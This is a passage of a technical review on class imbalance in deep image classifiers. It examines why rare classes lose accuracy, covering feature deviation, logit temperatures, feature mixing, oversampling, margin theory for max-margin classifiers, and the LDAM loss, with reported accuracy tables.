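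Ma and colleagues interpret their curves differently, suggesting that the decision boundary shifts further towards the rare classes as the distance from the manifold grows. With a linear last layer, the boundary itself is flat and fixed, but among feature vectors that have all moved by $L$, it is displaced by an amount proportional to $L$. This displacement is towards the rare classes, as they suggest, if $U$ favours the common classes, and towards the common classes if it does not.

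Some of the moved feature vectors may also correspond to no image. The features of a standard ResNet-18 are averages of non-negative numbers, but a long move along $U$ can make some of them negative. Fog or a new camera would never produce negative features, and would move the features of different images by different amounts and in different directions.

### Training images and new images

All the long-tailed curves come from training images, as do Ma and colleagues' later measurements of the RIF at an imbalance ratio of 100. They conjecture that the unfairness "may be even worse on the test set", but report no test-set curve.

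A rare class's margins may be smaller on new images, since the feature vectors of its test images tend to lie away from those of its training images. The measured loss could still be smaller, because a rare class that starts with low test accuracy has fewer points to lose than on the training set. This floor effect might make the RIF lower on the test set even if a larger share of the class's correct predictions failed. *Augmenting Deep Classifiers with Polynomial Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on long-tailed CIFAR-10 classified 64.5% of test images correctly at an imbalance ratio of 200 and 87.7% at a ratio of 10.

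### Adding noise to rare features during training

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy that they call orthogonal uncertainty representation, or OUR. During training, it moves each feature vector of a rare class a random distance along $U$:

$$f' = f + \mu\,\bar{\lambda}\,\varepsilon\,U.$$

Here $\bar{\lambda}$ is the average of the ten largest eigenvalues, $\varepsilon$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution for each feature vector, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the noise. The features of common classes do not move. Values of $\mu$ between 0.01 and 0.03 worked best, depending on the dataset. At higher values, accuracy fell again. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the noise overwhelming the few real examples.

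The direction $U$ changes as the network learns, and recomputing it from scratch would require another pass through all the training images. OUR avoids this by saving each batch's covariance matrix, combining the matrices at the end of a pass, and using the resulting $U$ for the next pass. This works because features change slowly after the first few passes.

Since $\varepsilon$ is negative as often as it is positive, the noise covers both $U$ and $-U$. A network can reduce its training loss under this noise by giving rare classes larger margins or by making the last layer's weights more similar along $U$. Either change would flatten the curves in Ma and colleagues' test. Larger margins could also help against other shifts, but more similar weights along $U$ would protect only against movement in that direction.

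OUR lowered the RIF when Ma and colleagues added it to four training methods, including ordinary training, at a ratio of 100. This is weak evidence of general robustness because they trained and tested along the same kind of direction. Yucel and colleagues found that defences against adversarial attacks did not protect the zero-shot models described earlier against noise, blur and similar corruptions, so protection against one kind of change may not carry over to another.

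The gains on ordinary test images are more informative, because their features have not been moved along $U$. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, adding OUR to ordinary training raised overall accuracy from 70.3% to 72.1% at a ratio of 100, from 74.8% to 76.1% at 50, and from 86.3% to 87.5% at 10. The next table covers ImageNet-LT, where common classes have more than 100 training images and rare ones fewer than 20. Two of its rows start from cRT, which retrains the last layer on class-balanced batches.

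| Network and training | Common classes | Rare classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10, ordinary | 59.7% → 60.0% | 5.7% → 8.1% | 37.3% → 38.5% |
| ResNet-10, cRT | 53.8% → 54.0% | 25.4% → 26.7% | 43.2% → 44.0% |
| ResNeXt-101, ordinary | 69.6% → 69.9% | 15.6% → 17.1% | 49.6% → 50.6% |
| ResNeXt-101, cRT | 66.2% → 66.4% | 30.8% → 32.6% | 53.3% → 54.4% |

Rare classes gained 1.3 to 2.4 points in these cases, and common classes gained slightly too. Moving the decision boundary usually raises one group's accuracy and lowers the other's, so OUR seems to do something else. With a third network, ResNeXt-50, Ma and colleagues report a gain of 7.5 points on rare classes over ordinary training. This is several times the gain with the smaller and larger networks, and they do not explain the difference. Their tables don't show how much results vary across training runs, so a single gain of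 about 1 point could be chance, but gains of this size across so many methods and datasets are unlikely to be chance.

The strength of the noise is also unclear, because the sample code in the paper calculates $\bar{\lambda}$ by averaging entries of the eigenvectors instead of the eigenvalues. If the experiments used that code, the amount of noise did not match the formula.

Other kinds of noise can also improve accuracy on rare classes, even when the training images look nothing like slightly shifted photographs. *Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data* (2021) introduced OPeN, which adds images of pure random noise to the training data. One experiment on long-tailed CIFAR-100 replaced these images with real images that had noise added. Accuracy on the 20 smallest classes, which had 5 to 12 real images each, increased with the strength of the added noise. It levelled off once the images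 were practically pure noise, at the same accuracy as with OPeN's own noise images.

The choice of direction may still help. Ma and colleagues added OPeN and OUR separately to two methods designed for long-tailed data. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, OPeN raised the accuracy of each method by 0.4 points, while OUR raised it by 1.0 and 1.2 points. Measured by RIF, OPeN did nearly as well as OUR at short distances and worse at long ones. These results suggest that training with noise along $U$ is useful, but they do not establish that fragility along $U$ caused the rare classes' lower accuracy.

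### Corruption tests on long-tailed models

Repeating the experiment with graded corruptions, such as those in CIFAR-10-C, would be more realistic because they alter test images. No published study appears to plot per-class accuracy against corruption severity for networks trained on long-tailed data.

*Rebalanced Siamese Contrastive Mining for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) compares ResCom, a method for long-tailed data, with balanced softmax and two other methods at each severity level of ImageNet-C. ResCom's accuracy fell less than theirs as severity increased. The comparison uses accuracy over all classes, so the advantage could have come from common classes, rare classes or both.

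The ImageNet-C results in *Focal-SAM* have the opposite limitation because they separate classes by size but average over severity. Accuracy on medium-sized classes, those with 20 to 100 training images, fell from 70.5% on clean images to 41.4% on corrupted ones. They lost 41% of their original accuracy, compared with 37% for common classes and 49% for rare ones. Smaller classes therefore lost a larger share of their accuracy, though medium and common classes lost nearly the same number of percentage points.

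*Focal-SAM* proposes a method that perturbs the network's weights during training, whereas OUR perturbs its features. The method penalises networks whose training loss rises sharply when the weights change slightly, with a stronger penalty for rare classes. It raised rare-class accuracy by 3.4 points on clean images and 3.7 points on corrupted ones. On corrupted images, rare classes still lost 45% of their clean accuracy, compared with 35% for common classes, so the gap between these losses narrowed only from 12 points to 10.

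Even a per-class corruption curve would need a comparison with a model trained on balanced data, because some classes are more fragile than others even with the same number of training images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), a network trained on the full, balanced CIFAR-10 correctly classified 93.7% of clean test images and 41.6% of images with added Gaussian noise. Dogs were the most vulnerable class under most of the corruptions. Under Gaussian noise, accuracy was far higher on frogs than on any other class, because the network labelled many noisy images of other classes as frogs.

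The frog result resembles the constant offset in Ma and colleagues' test because the noise seems to have pushed images of many classes towards the same answer. Class size could not have determined which class benefited in that network. If frog were rare in a long-tailed dataset, the same effect could make it look robust, and if dog were rare, its existing weakness could be mistaken for an effect of imbalance. A balanced control at the same severity would separate the effect of imbalance from these differences between classes, as would repeating the training with different classes made rare.

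## Long-tailed CIFAR-10 in training and in testing

A network trained on long-tailed CIFAR-10 classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so Ma and colleagues had to move feature vectors artificially to make it misclassify images from rare classes. On new images from the same source, the network does badly on rare classes even without this change.

Ye and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100. Its training accuracy was close to 100% on every class. Its test accuracy averaged 71.1% and dropped sharply on the rare classes, though they plot the accuracy of each class without giving numbers. *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data* (Dablain, Jacobson and colleagues, 2022) gives per-class figures for a similar experiment. Accuracy on the largest class fell from 98.2% in training to 94.1% in testing, while accuracy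 on the smallest class fell from 96.0% (48 of 50 images) to 62.3%. In the same paper, a network trained on the full, balanced dataset averaged 92.65% on the test images.

### Measuring feature deviation

Ye and colleagues suspected that the feature vectors of new rare-class images lie in a different place from those of the training images. To check, they scaled every feature vector to length 1 and measured the distance between each class's average training vector and its average test vector:

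$$\text{dis}(c) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Big\lVert \text{mean}\big(S_K\{f(x_{\text{train}}^{(c)})\}\big) - \text{mean}\{f(x_{\text{test}}^{(c)})\}\Big\rVert .$$

$S_K$ draws $K$ training images of class $c$ at random, where $K$ is the size of the smallest class, here 50. The result is an average over $R = 1{,}000$ draws.

The equal draws matter because an average of fewer vectors is noisier. If a class's feature vectors typically lie 0.5 from their true mean, an average of 50 vectors will be off by about 0.07 and an average of 5,000 by about 0.007. Without equal draws, the smallest class would appear to deviate more even if its training and test features followed the same distribution.

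With this correction, the distance still grew as the number of training images fell. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes of small photographs) and on a version of iNaturalist with enough validation images per class to measure the distance.

Two controls suggest that the deviation comes from training the feature extractor on the imbalanced data, not from the images themselves. A network trained on the full, balanced CIFAR-10 showed no such trend across classes. Neither did a network trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which Ye and colleagues used as a fixed feature extractor for the long-tailed CIFAR-10 images. The 50 images of the smallest class therefore look like a fair sample when their features come from a network that has not trained on them.

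Ye and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Tiny-ImageNet features, but it still misclassified many training images from rare classes. This is underfitting, as in the example of two overlapping classes, and reweighting helped. A network trained end to end on the imbalanced data instead overfits its rare classes, so the two models can have similar test accuracies for opposite reasons. Ye and colleagues kept the borrowed extractor frozen in this control, and fine-tuning it on imbalanced data could bring the deviation back.

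### From features to logits

As in Ma and colleagues' test, a change in the features does harm only if it narrows the gap between the true class's logit and another class's. Feature deviation narrows this gap for rare classes. On training images, the average true-class logit was similar for common and rare classes, even though the last layer had longer weight vectors for the common ones. On test images, the average true-class logit fell, especially for rare classes. The logits of other classes changed less, but some common-class logits rose on rare-class images. For the smallest classes, the average true-class logit was close to or even below the average logit of some other class.

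Dablain, Jacobson and colleagues offer one reason why the true-class logit falls so far. A logit is a sum of contributions, one for each of the 64 features in a ResNet-32. For each training image, they counted how many of the largest contributions it took to exceed the highest logit of any other class. Two were enough for over 90% of the images in each of the four smallest classes, but for fewer than 60% in the four largest. The largest average contribution was about 8.3 in the four smallest classes and 2.6 in the other six.

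A rare class thus depends on a few strong features, and losing one of them hurts accuracy. In misclassified test images, many of the strongest features of rare classes were only about half as strong as in training. This does not prove that the weaker features caused the errors, because choosing misclassified images also selects for weak features.

### How much comes from the last layer

To separate the effect of the last layer from that of the features, Ye and colleagues replaced the last layer with a rule that assigns each test image to the class whose average training vector is nearest. This rule has no weights that could grow larger for common classes. They then repeated the test with the average test vectors, which removes the deviation between the training and test averages. That version needs the test labels, so it serves only as an upper bound.

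| Training method | Learned last layer | Nearest training average | Nearest test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.1% | 77.0% | 79.5% |
| Resampling | 71.2% | 72.3% | 75.8% |
| Reweighting | 72.6% | 77.0% | 79.3% |

With ordinary training, replacing the last layer raised accuracy by 5.9 points, and correcting the averages added another 2.5. By this test, the difference between training and test averages is a fairly small part of the problem. Even with the correct averages, one image in five was still closer to the wrong class because the features of different classes overlap.

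In another experiment, Ye and colleagues compared the damage to the features with the damage to the last layer. They built a balanced training set with the same total number of images as the long-tailed one. They then trained a feature extractor on each set, froze it, and trained a new last layer on the other set.

| | Last layer from balanced data | Last layer from long-tailed data |
|---|---|---|
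| **Features from balanced data** | 85.6% | 82.2% |
| **Features from long-tailed data** | 77.7% | 71.1% |

Compared with the fully balanced network, imbalance in the last layer alone lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and imbalance in the features alone lowered it by 7.9. Together they lowered it by 14.5 points, more than the sum of the separate drops, so biased boundaries do more harm when the features are already poor.

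Dablain, Jacobson and colleagues took features from a network trained on the long-tailed dataset and retrained the last layer on all 50,000 images of the balanced one. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to only 78.6%, compared with 92.65% for a network trained entirely on the balanced dataset. Part of the remaining 14-point gap comes from the amount of data, since the long-tailed feature extractor had trained on only a quarter as many images. Ye and colleagues kept the total number of images equal and still found that features were the larger cause.

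### Resampling and reweighting

The table of nearest averages also shows why resampling helps so little. Resampling left the accuracy of the learned last layer almost unchanged and lowered the upper bound from 79.5% to 75.8%, so some of the loss comes from classes that are harder to tell apart even after correcting the averages. Reweighting left the features about as useful as before. Neither method reduced the deviation, and in some cases it grew.

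Samuel and Chechik (2021), in *Distributional Robustness Loss for Long-tail Learning*, found that resampling also damaged the features on long-tailed CIFAR-100. They froze the features from ordinary and resampled training and fitted three kinds of last layer to each. The resampled features did worse with all three, by 3.6 to 5.1 points.

Resampling does not always fail, though. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared resampling with ordinary training on four long-tailed datasets. The first two contain handwritten digits and pictures of clothing on plain backgrounds.

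| Dataset | Rare classes, ordinary → resampled | All classes, ordinary → resampled |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.0% → 77.7% | 65.8% → 90.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.0% → 82.8% | 45.6% → 80.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.8% → 6.2% | 39.1% → 34.1% |
| ImageNet-LT | 4.7% → 16.7% | 35.0% → 37.6% |

Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to backgrounds. When training repeats the same few photographs of a rare class many times, the network can learn their backgrounds instead of the object. To test this, they gave each image of a common digit one of ten colours at random, but gave all images of a rare digit the same colour. Resampling then did worse than ordinary training on both common and rare digits.

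This supports their explanation but does not rule out others, because they also changed labels at random in the coloured version, with a probability of one in four. Resampling repeats those wrong labels as well as the colours. The digit and clothing networks also trained for only eight passes through the data. An accuracy of zero on rare classes after so little training may reflect underfitting, which resampling is known to reduce.

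### Class-dependent temperatures

Since they could not prevent the deviation, Ye and colleagues tried to compensate for it. Their method, class-dependent temperatures (CDT), divides each logit by a class-specific number during training:

$$\text{training logit of class } c = \frac{w_c\cdot f(x)}{a_c}, \qquad a_c = \left(\frac{N_{\max}}{N_c}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$, $N_{\max}$ is the number in the largest class, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly $a_c$ depends on class size. At $\gamma = 0.3$ and an imbalance ratio of 100, $a_c$ is 1 for the largest class and about 4 for the smallest. Dividing by $a_c$ shrinks the logits of rare classes in training, as the deviation will in testing, so the network has to produce larger logits to fit the data. At test time the classifier does not divide by $a_c$.

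Suppose ordinary training gives training images from a rare class a true-class logit of 10. On test images that logit falls to 3, below a rival logit of 4, so the network misclassifies them. Under CDT, the true-class logit has to reach about 40 in training to equal 10 after the division. If it then falls by the same proportion on test images, it is still about 12, well above the rival logit.

CDT raised test accuracy from 71.1% to 79.4%. Ye and colleagues point out that the deviation remained, and their nearest-average test confirms that the features had hardly improved. With the test averages, accuracy was 79.4% for CDT and 79.5% for ordinary training. The gain came from the learned last layer, which now matched the upper bound. Raising $\gamma$ gradually lowered accuracy on common classes, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ the overall average had fallen to 77.2%.

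CDT resembles balanced softmax, but it divides the logits instead of adding a constant to them. Both methods do better with Ren and colleagues' training recipe, which uses stronger random distortions of the images and 500 passes instead of 200. With this recipe, ordinary training reached 79.1%, balanced softmax 83.1% and CDT 84.5%. The recipe improved ordinary training by about as much as CDT had, without any correction for class size.

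### Why training pushes rare features too far

A later paper, *Procrustean Training for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (Ye, Zhan and Chao, 2021), traces the deviation to the order in which a network learns its classes. Early in training, the network labels most images of rare classes as common ones. It fits the rare images only near the end, when it has to push their features across boundaries that the common classes have already established.

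The gradient, which gives the direction and strength of each training step, determines the size of the push. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability that the network assigns to the common class, and $w$ the weights of the last layer. The gradient on a feature vector has length $p\lVert w\rVert$ for a rare image and $(1-p)\lVert w\rVert$ for a common one. If the network gives every image a 95% chance of being common, the push on a rare image is 19 times as strong as on a common one. Ye, Zhan and Chao argue that these large gradients move the features of rare training images further than necessary, based on details that new images do not share.

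*On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same order of learning on 30 two-class datasets, most of which contain no images. In most of them, training accuracy on the rare class dropped to zero in the first passes and later rose to nearly 100%, but test accuracy stayed lower. One exception had an imbalance ratio of 110 but well-separated classes, and the network learned both equally well. Another had a similar ratio but about 1,290 rare examples. Its rare-class accuracy did not drop to zero early on, though the network still learned that class more slowly. The number of rare examples and the overlap between classes therefore matter as well as the ratio.

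To slow down the learning of common classes, Ye, Zhan and Chao mix the intermediate features of each common-class image with those of another image in the batch, and keep the original label:

$$\tilde z_1 = (1-\lambda)\,z_1 + \lambda\,z_2 .$$

The weight $\lambda$ is random, with an upper limit near 0.5 for the largest classes and near 0 for the smallest. The mixed images are harder to classify, so the network can't fit the common classes first. When $z_2$ comes from a rare image, the mixing also produces a gradient that partly cancels the push on that image.

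In a test with two classes of 5,000 images and two of 50, the mixing raised accuracy from 78.3% to 83.7% and brought the training and test features of the rare classes much closer together. On the long-tailed dataset, it raised accuracy to 78.5% and clearly reduced the deviation, which CDT does not do. CDT was still slightly more accurate there, at 79.4%, so reducing the deviation does not guarantee higher accuracy than compensating for it well. When half the classes had 5,000 images and half had 50, mixing reached 80.1% and CDT 76.5%.

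The results are consistent with the gradient explanation but do not rule out others. Mixing features also makes the network's task harder, which could reduce overfitting even if gradient size did not matter. In theory, linear classifiers can also overfit rare classes because those classes have few examples, even when the features do not change.

### Feature ranges and oversampling

*Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (Dablain, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2022) compares ranges instead of averages. For each feature and class, it measures how far the test images' values extend beyond the range of the training images' values, counting any value inside that range as zero. The gap was wider for rare classes on all four of the paper's datasets. It was also two to almost four times as wide for wrong predictions as for correct ones.

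A range can reveal differences in spread that an average would miss, but it depends strongly on the number of images. Dablain, Krawczyk and colleagues do not describe drawing equal numbers from each class. Suppose a feature follows the same normal distribution in training and testing, with 1,000 test images per class. On average, the largest test value would exceed the largest of 50 training values by about 1.0 standard deviation, but it would exceed the largest of 5,000 by only about 0.05. Rare classes would therefore have a wider gap even if the network treated every class alike. The wider gap is real, because the last layer was not trained on such values, but it is weaker evidence that training displaced the features than Ye and colleagues' measure is.

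SMOTE, a common remedy for imbalance, creates synthetic examples between pairs of real examples from the same class, so they always lie within the existing range of that class. Dablain, Krawczyk and colleagues propose expansive oversampling, which pairs each rare example with a nearby example of another class and places new points along the line through both. These points widen the range of the rare class. The last layer then trains on them for ten passes while the feature extractor stays frozen.

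This method raised accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10 from 72.6% to 75.8%, compared with 73.9% for SMOTE on the same features. It also narrowed the range gap, but this was inevitable because the synthetic points count as training data, while the features of the test images did not change.

The description places the new points towards the neighbouring class, but the formula in the published algorithm moves them away from it, so it is unclear which side of the rare examples they should lie on. The choice could affect accuracy. Terven and colleagues tested synthetic points between rare examples and their strongest rival class on long-tailed CIFAR-100. Accuracy on rare classes was 20.7%, compared with 25.1% when they retrained the last layer without the points. The strongest rival is often a common class, and they suggest that the points pulled the rare class's weights towards it. When they chose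 rivals at random, rare-class accuracy was 26.1%, but they ran that version only once.

### Allowing for a poor sample

When a class has few images, their average feature vector may be far from the class's true centre. Samuel and Chechik's method, DRO-LT, assumes that the true centre lies somewhere in a ball around this estimate. Training pulls images of the class towards the estimated centre and pushes others away, with a margin that allows for the worst position of the true centre within the ball. In one version, the ball's radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the class size. In the best-performing version, the network learns the radius.

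DRO-LT had a much smaller gap between training and test error on rare classes than ordinary training did, and about the same gap on common ones. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 82.6%. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 7.4% to 23.8% on rare classes and fell from 65.5% to 64.7% on common ones.

DRO-LT also retrains the last layer on balanced batches, so only part of this gain comes from better features. With the same retraining, ordinary features reached 41.2% overall on CIFAR-100 and DRO-LT features reached 47.3%, so the features account for about 6 points. The ball itself made little difference to rare classes, whose accuracy was already 22.2% with the radius set to zero. Pulling each class together around its estimated centre and retraining the last layer seem to matter more for these classes than allowing for error in the centre.

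Samuel and Chechik attribute the problem to an unrepresentative sample, and Ye and colleagues to the training of the feature extractor. These explanations are compatible, because fifty images can be representative on average, as the Tiny-ImageNet features suggest, and still share accidental details that a network can use to memorise them.

### Adding a real shift

Ye and colleagues distinguish feature deviation from domain shift, in which training and test images come from different sources, such as drawings and photographs. Here both sets of images come from CIFAR-10, so the smallest class's drop from 96.0% to 62.3% is a failure to generalise, not a decline under shift.

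It does suggest that rare classes would enter such a shift at a disadvantage. Suppose the gap between the true-class logit and the largest other logit is normally distributed, with the same standard deviation in the largest and smallest classes and means chosen to match their test accuracies of 94.1% and 62.3%, respectively. Suppose also that a shift lowers every gap by the same amount.

| Reduction in the logit gap | Largest class | Smallest class |
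|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 62.3% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 85.6% | 42.6% |
| 1 standard deviation | 71.3% | 24.6% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 52.5% | 11.8% |

In the first step, the smallest class loses 20 points of accuracy and the largest loses 9. In the third step, the smallest loses 13 and the largest loses 19, because the smallest class has less accuracy left to lose (the floor effect). The smallest class still loses a larger share of its remaining accuracy at every step. Starting closer to the decision boundary is enough to produce this pattern, even if the smallest class is no more sensitive to the shift.

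These experiments don't show whether real shifts also move rare-class features further. One reason to expect this is reliance on a few strong features, since blur or noise that weakens one of them would remove much of the logit. Another is reliance on backgrounds. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) argues that scarce, biased examples make accidental cues unusually consistent within a rare class and easy to fit. Such cues may disappear when the setting changes. Researchers could test directly whether rare-class features move further by applying Ye and colleagues' measure to clean and corrupted versions of the same test images, for each class and severity level.

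## A linear classifier in high dimensions: why overfitting costs the rare class more

Ye and colleagues traced much of the loss on rare classes to how the feature extractor is trained. But a linear classifier can also overfit a rare class even when the features are fixed and the training examples are a fair sample of the class. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) shows how this happens for two classes when the number of features is comparable to the number of examples.

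### The model

Each input is a list of $d$ numbers. A fraction $\pi$ of inputs belong to the rare class, labelled $y = +1$, and the rest to the common class, labelled $y = -1$. The inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, centred at $+\mu$ for the rare class and $-\mu$ for the common class. The length of $\mu$ is the signal strength. The model resembles the earlier example of two overlapping classes on a line, except that the classifier now has to learn the direction of $\mu$ from $n$ training examples.

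A linear classifier computes a logit $f(x) = \beta \cdot x + \beta_0$ and predicts the rare class when the logit is positive. The signed logit $y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is correct. If $\beta$ has length 1, the signed logit is also the example's margin. Lyu and colleagues study the maximum-margin classifier, also called a support vector machine, which makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible:

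$$\text{maximise } \kappa \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(\beta \cdot x_i + \beta_0) \ge \kappa \ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

This classifier is relevant to neural networks because logistic regression, the two-class version of a softmax layer, approaches the maximum-margin boundary when trained for long enough on data that a flat boundary can separate.

### Why a flat boundary can separate overlapping classes

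If three points in a plane do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate them by class however they are labeled. In $d$ dimensions, a flat boundary can do the same for $d + 1$ points. When $d$ is large and the labels are random and evenly split, such a boundary almost certainly exists for up to about two examples per dimension. This limit is higher if the classes really differ or are imbalanced.

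Lyu and colleagues prove that a flat boundary almost certainly separates the training data when $n/d$ is below a sharp threshold, and that almost certainly none does above it. For a signal strength of 1.75 and a rare class of 15%, their formula gives a threshold of about 18 examples per dimension. With 4,000 dimensions, a flat boundary could therefore separate up to about 72,000 training examples. The classes still overlap, so even a classifier that used the true $\mu$ and put its boundary halfway between them would get 4% of new inputs wrong.

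### How training hides the errors

For a new input, the signed logit is approximately

$$\rho\lVert\mu\rVert + G + y\beta_0,$$

where $G$ is a standard normal variable and $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between $\beta$ and $\mu$. If the classifier had found the right direction, $\rho$ would be 1. The signed logits of each class thus follow a normal curve, centred at $\rho\lVert\mu\rVert + \beta_0$ for the rare class and $\rho\lVert\mu\rVert - \beta_0$ for the common class.

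For a typical training example, the signed logit is instead

$$\max\{\kappa,\ \rho\lVert\mu\rVert + G + y\beta_0\}.$$

This is a rectified normal distribution, which has the same curve except that every value below $\kappa$ is raised to exactly $\kappa$. All training examples end up on the correct side, so training accuracy is 100%. The values for new inputs are not raised, so the part of the curve below zero becomes test error.

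The push comes from the part of $\beta$ orthogonal to $\mu$. This part can line up with the noise in particular training examples and raise their signed logits, but it is unrelated to the noise in new inputs. Averaged over all training examples, the squared push cannot exceed $(1-\rho^2)\,d/n$. This limit rises with the number of dimensions per example. It also rises as $\beta$ tilts further from $\mu$, but tilting weakens the signal.

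### The simulation

Lyu and colleagues simulated 10,000 training examples in 4,000 dimensions, with a signal strength of 1.75 and 15% of examples in the rare class. More than half of the rare class's curve lay below the margin. They plot the result, and the values below come from solving their equations for these settings.

| | Rare class | Common class |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples (expected) | 1,500 | 8,500 |
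| Centre of the signed logits on new inputs | 0.67 | 1.86 |
| Share of the curve below the margin of 0.94 | 61% | 18% |
| Average push per training example | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 74.9% | 96.9% |

The learned direction is about 44 degrees away from the true one. A classifier that used the true direction and minimised total errors would reach 89.5% accuracy on the rare class and 98.8% on the common class. Overfitting therefore lowers accuracy by about 15 points on the rare class and about 2 on the common class.

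### Why the rare class needs more pushing

Both classes share one limit on how far their examples can be pushed, and it applies to the average over all examples. There are fewer rare examples, so pushing all of them some distance uses much less of the limit than pushing every common example equally far. The classifier can therefore fit the training set using the least of this limit by placing the boundary close to the rare class and pushing the rare examples farther.

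At the best boundary, the total push is the same in both classes. Moving the boundary a tiny distance towards the rare class slightly increases each push on a rare example and slightly decreases each push on a common one. Because the loss is the sum of the squared pushes, the rare class's part of it rises in proportion to that class's total push, and the common class's part falls in proportion to its own. These changes cancel at the best position, which requires equal totals. In the simulation, each total is about 830. There are 1,500 rare examples and 8,500 common ones, so the average push is 5.7 times as large for the rare class, which is also the imbalance ratio.

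If the rare class makes up 2% of the data instead of 15%, the same equations give an average push of 3.2 for rare examples. The centre of their curve on new inputs falls on the wrong side of the boundary by 1.2. Training accuracy is still 100% on both classes, but test accuracy is 12% on the rare class and 99.9% on the common class.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion. When the imbalance is severe, the rare examples have almost no effect on the direction of the maximum-margin classifier. In one setting, its test error stays above one in eight no matter how many dimensions there are, while the error of a classifier trained with a different loss falls to zero.

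### Checks on gene-expression, image and text features

Lyu and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on three kinds of real data. For images and text, they used features from frozen pretrained networks.

| Data | Features | Rare class | Rare share | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression in single blood cells | 2,000 genes | Memory T cells (against naive T cells) | 20% | 953 |
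| CIFAR-10 images | 512, from ResNet-18 | Deer (against dogs) | 10% | 555 |
| IMDb film reviews | 768, from the language model BERT | Negative reviews | 2% | 6,377 |

In all three cases, the test logits of each class roughly followed a normal curve, while the training logits piled up at the margin. The rare class had more of its curve cut off and lower test accuracy than the common class. In later slides, Lyu and colleagues added a fourth check, separating truthful answers (the rare class) from false ones using the internal activations of the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

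These checks support the predicted shape, but they compare plotted curves without a numerical measure of fit. The smallest rare class had only about 55 training images, too few to show the shape of a curve precisely. The ResNet-18 had learned its features from the full, balanced CIFAR-10 training set, so the image check does not measure any harm that imbalance does to the features.

### Margin rebalancing

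The ordinary maximum-margin classifier gives both classes the same smallest training margin. Margin rebalancing requires a margin of $\tau\kappa$ for the rare class and $\kappa$ for the common class, where $\tau$ is greater than 1. Lyu and colleagues prove that this leaves the direction $\beta$ unchanged and only adds a constant to the logit:

$$\beta_0(\tau) = \beta_0(1) + \frac{\tau - 1}{\tau + 1}\,\kappa(1).$$

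Like logit adjustment, it moves the boundary away from the rare class without improving what the classifier has learned. The next table shows the formula applied to the simulation.

| Margin ratio $\tau$ | Rare class | Common class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 74.9% | 96.9% |
| 1.5 | 80.8% | 95.2% |
| 2.6 | 86.1% | 92.6% |
| 4.4 (best average) | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The average of the two accuracies is highest when they are equal. The best ratio for this depends on the signal strength, the number of examples per dimension and the rare share $\pi$. It grows roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, so cutting the rare share to a quarter roughly doubles it. In the simulation, $1/\sqrt{\pi}$ is 2.6, while the best ratio is 4.4.

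Even with the best ratio, accuracy is only 89.7% on each class, whereas a boundary halfway between the classes in the true direction would give 96.0%. The wrong direction therefore lowers accuracy by about 6 points on both classes. The rest of the rare class's loss, from 89.7% to 74.9%, comes from the position of the boundary.

Lyu and colleagues also analyse severe imbalance, in which the rare share shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. What matters then is how many dimensions there are per rare example, $d/n_r$, compared with the signal:

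- If $d/n_r$ is far below $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, both classes approach 100% accuracy without rebalancing.
- If it lies well between $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ and $\lVert\mu\rVert^4$, accuracy on the rare class approaches zero without rebalancing, but a suitable ratio brings both classes close to 100%.
- If it is far above $\lVert\mu\rVert^4$, no ratio does better on average than guessing.

So a classifier can have near-zero accuracy on the rare class even when it has learned something about that class. In the middle case, it has learned a useful direction, but its boundary is in the wrong place.

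### LDAM, a version for neural networks

Neural networks already used unequal margins before this theory. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, introduced the LDAM loss, which is also the loss behind Liu and Burghardt's best camera-trap network. They started from an upper bound on the balanced test error. For two classes with $n_1$ and $n_2$ training examples and smallest training margins $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, the bound grows with

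$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}.$$

Moving the boundary without turning it raises one margin and lowers the other by the same amount. With the sum of the margins fixed, the bound is lowest when $\gamma_1^2\sqrt{n_1} = \gamma_2^2\sqrt{n_2}$, which makes each margin proportional to $n^{-1/4}$. A class with 50 images should therefore have a margin 3.2 times as large as that of a class with 5,000. Cao and colleagues note that a tighter bound could change the exponent to $-1/3$.

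LDAM applies this rule to any number of classes by subtracting $\Delta_y = C/n_y^{1/4}$ from the logit $z_y$ of the true class during training:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{e^{z_y - \Delta_y}}{e^{z_y - \Delta_y} + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j}}.$$

The constant $C$ sets the overall size of the margins. Cao and colleagues combined the loss with deferred reweighting, which adds class weights only after lowering the learning rate. They had found that reweighting or resampling from the start produced worse features.

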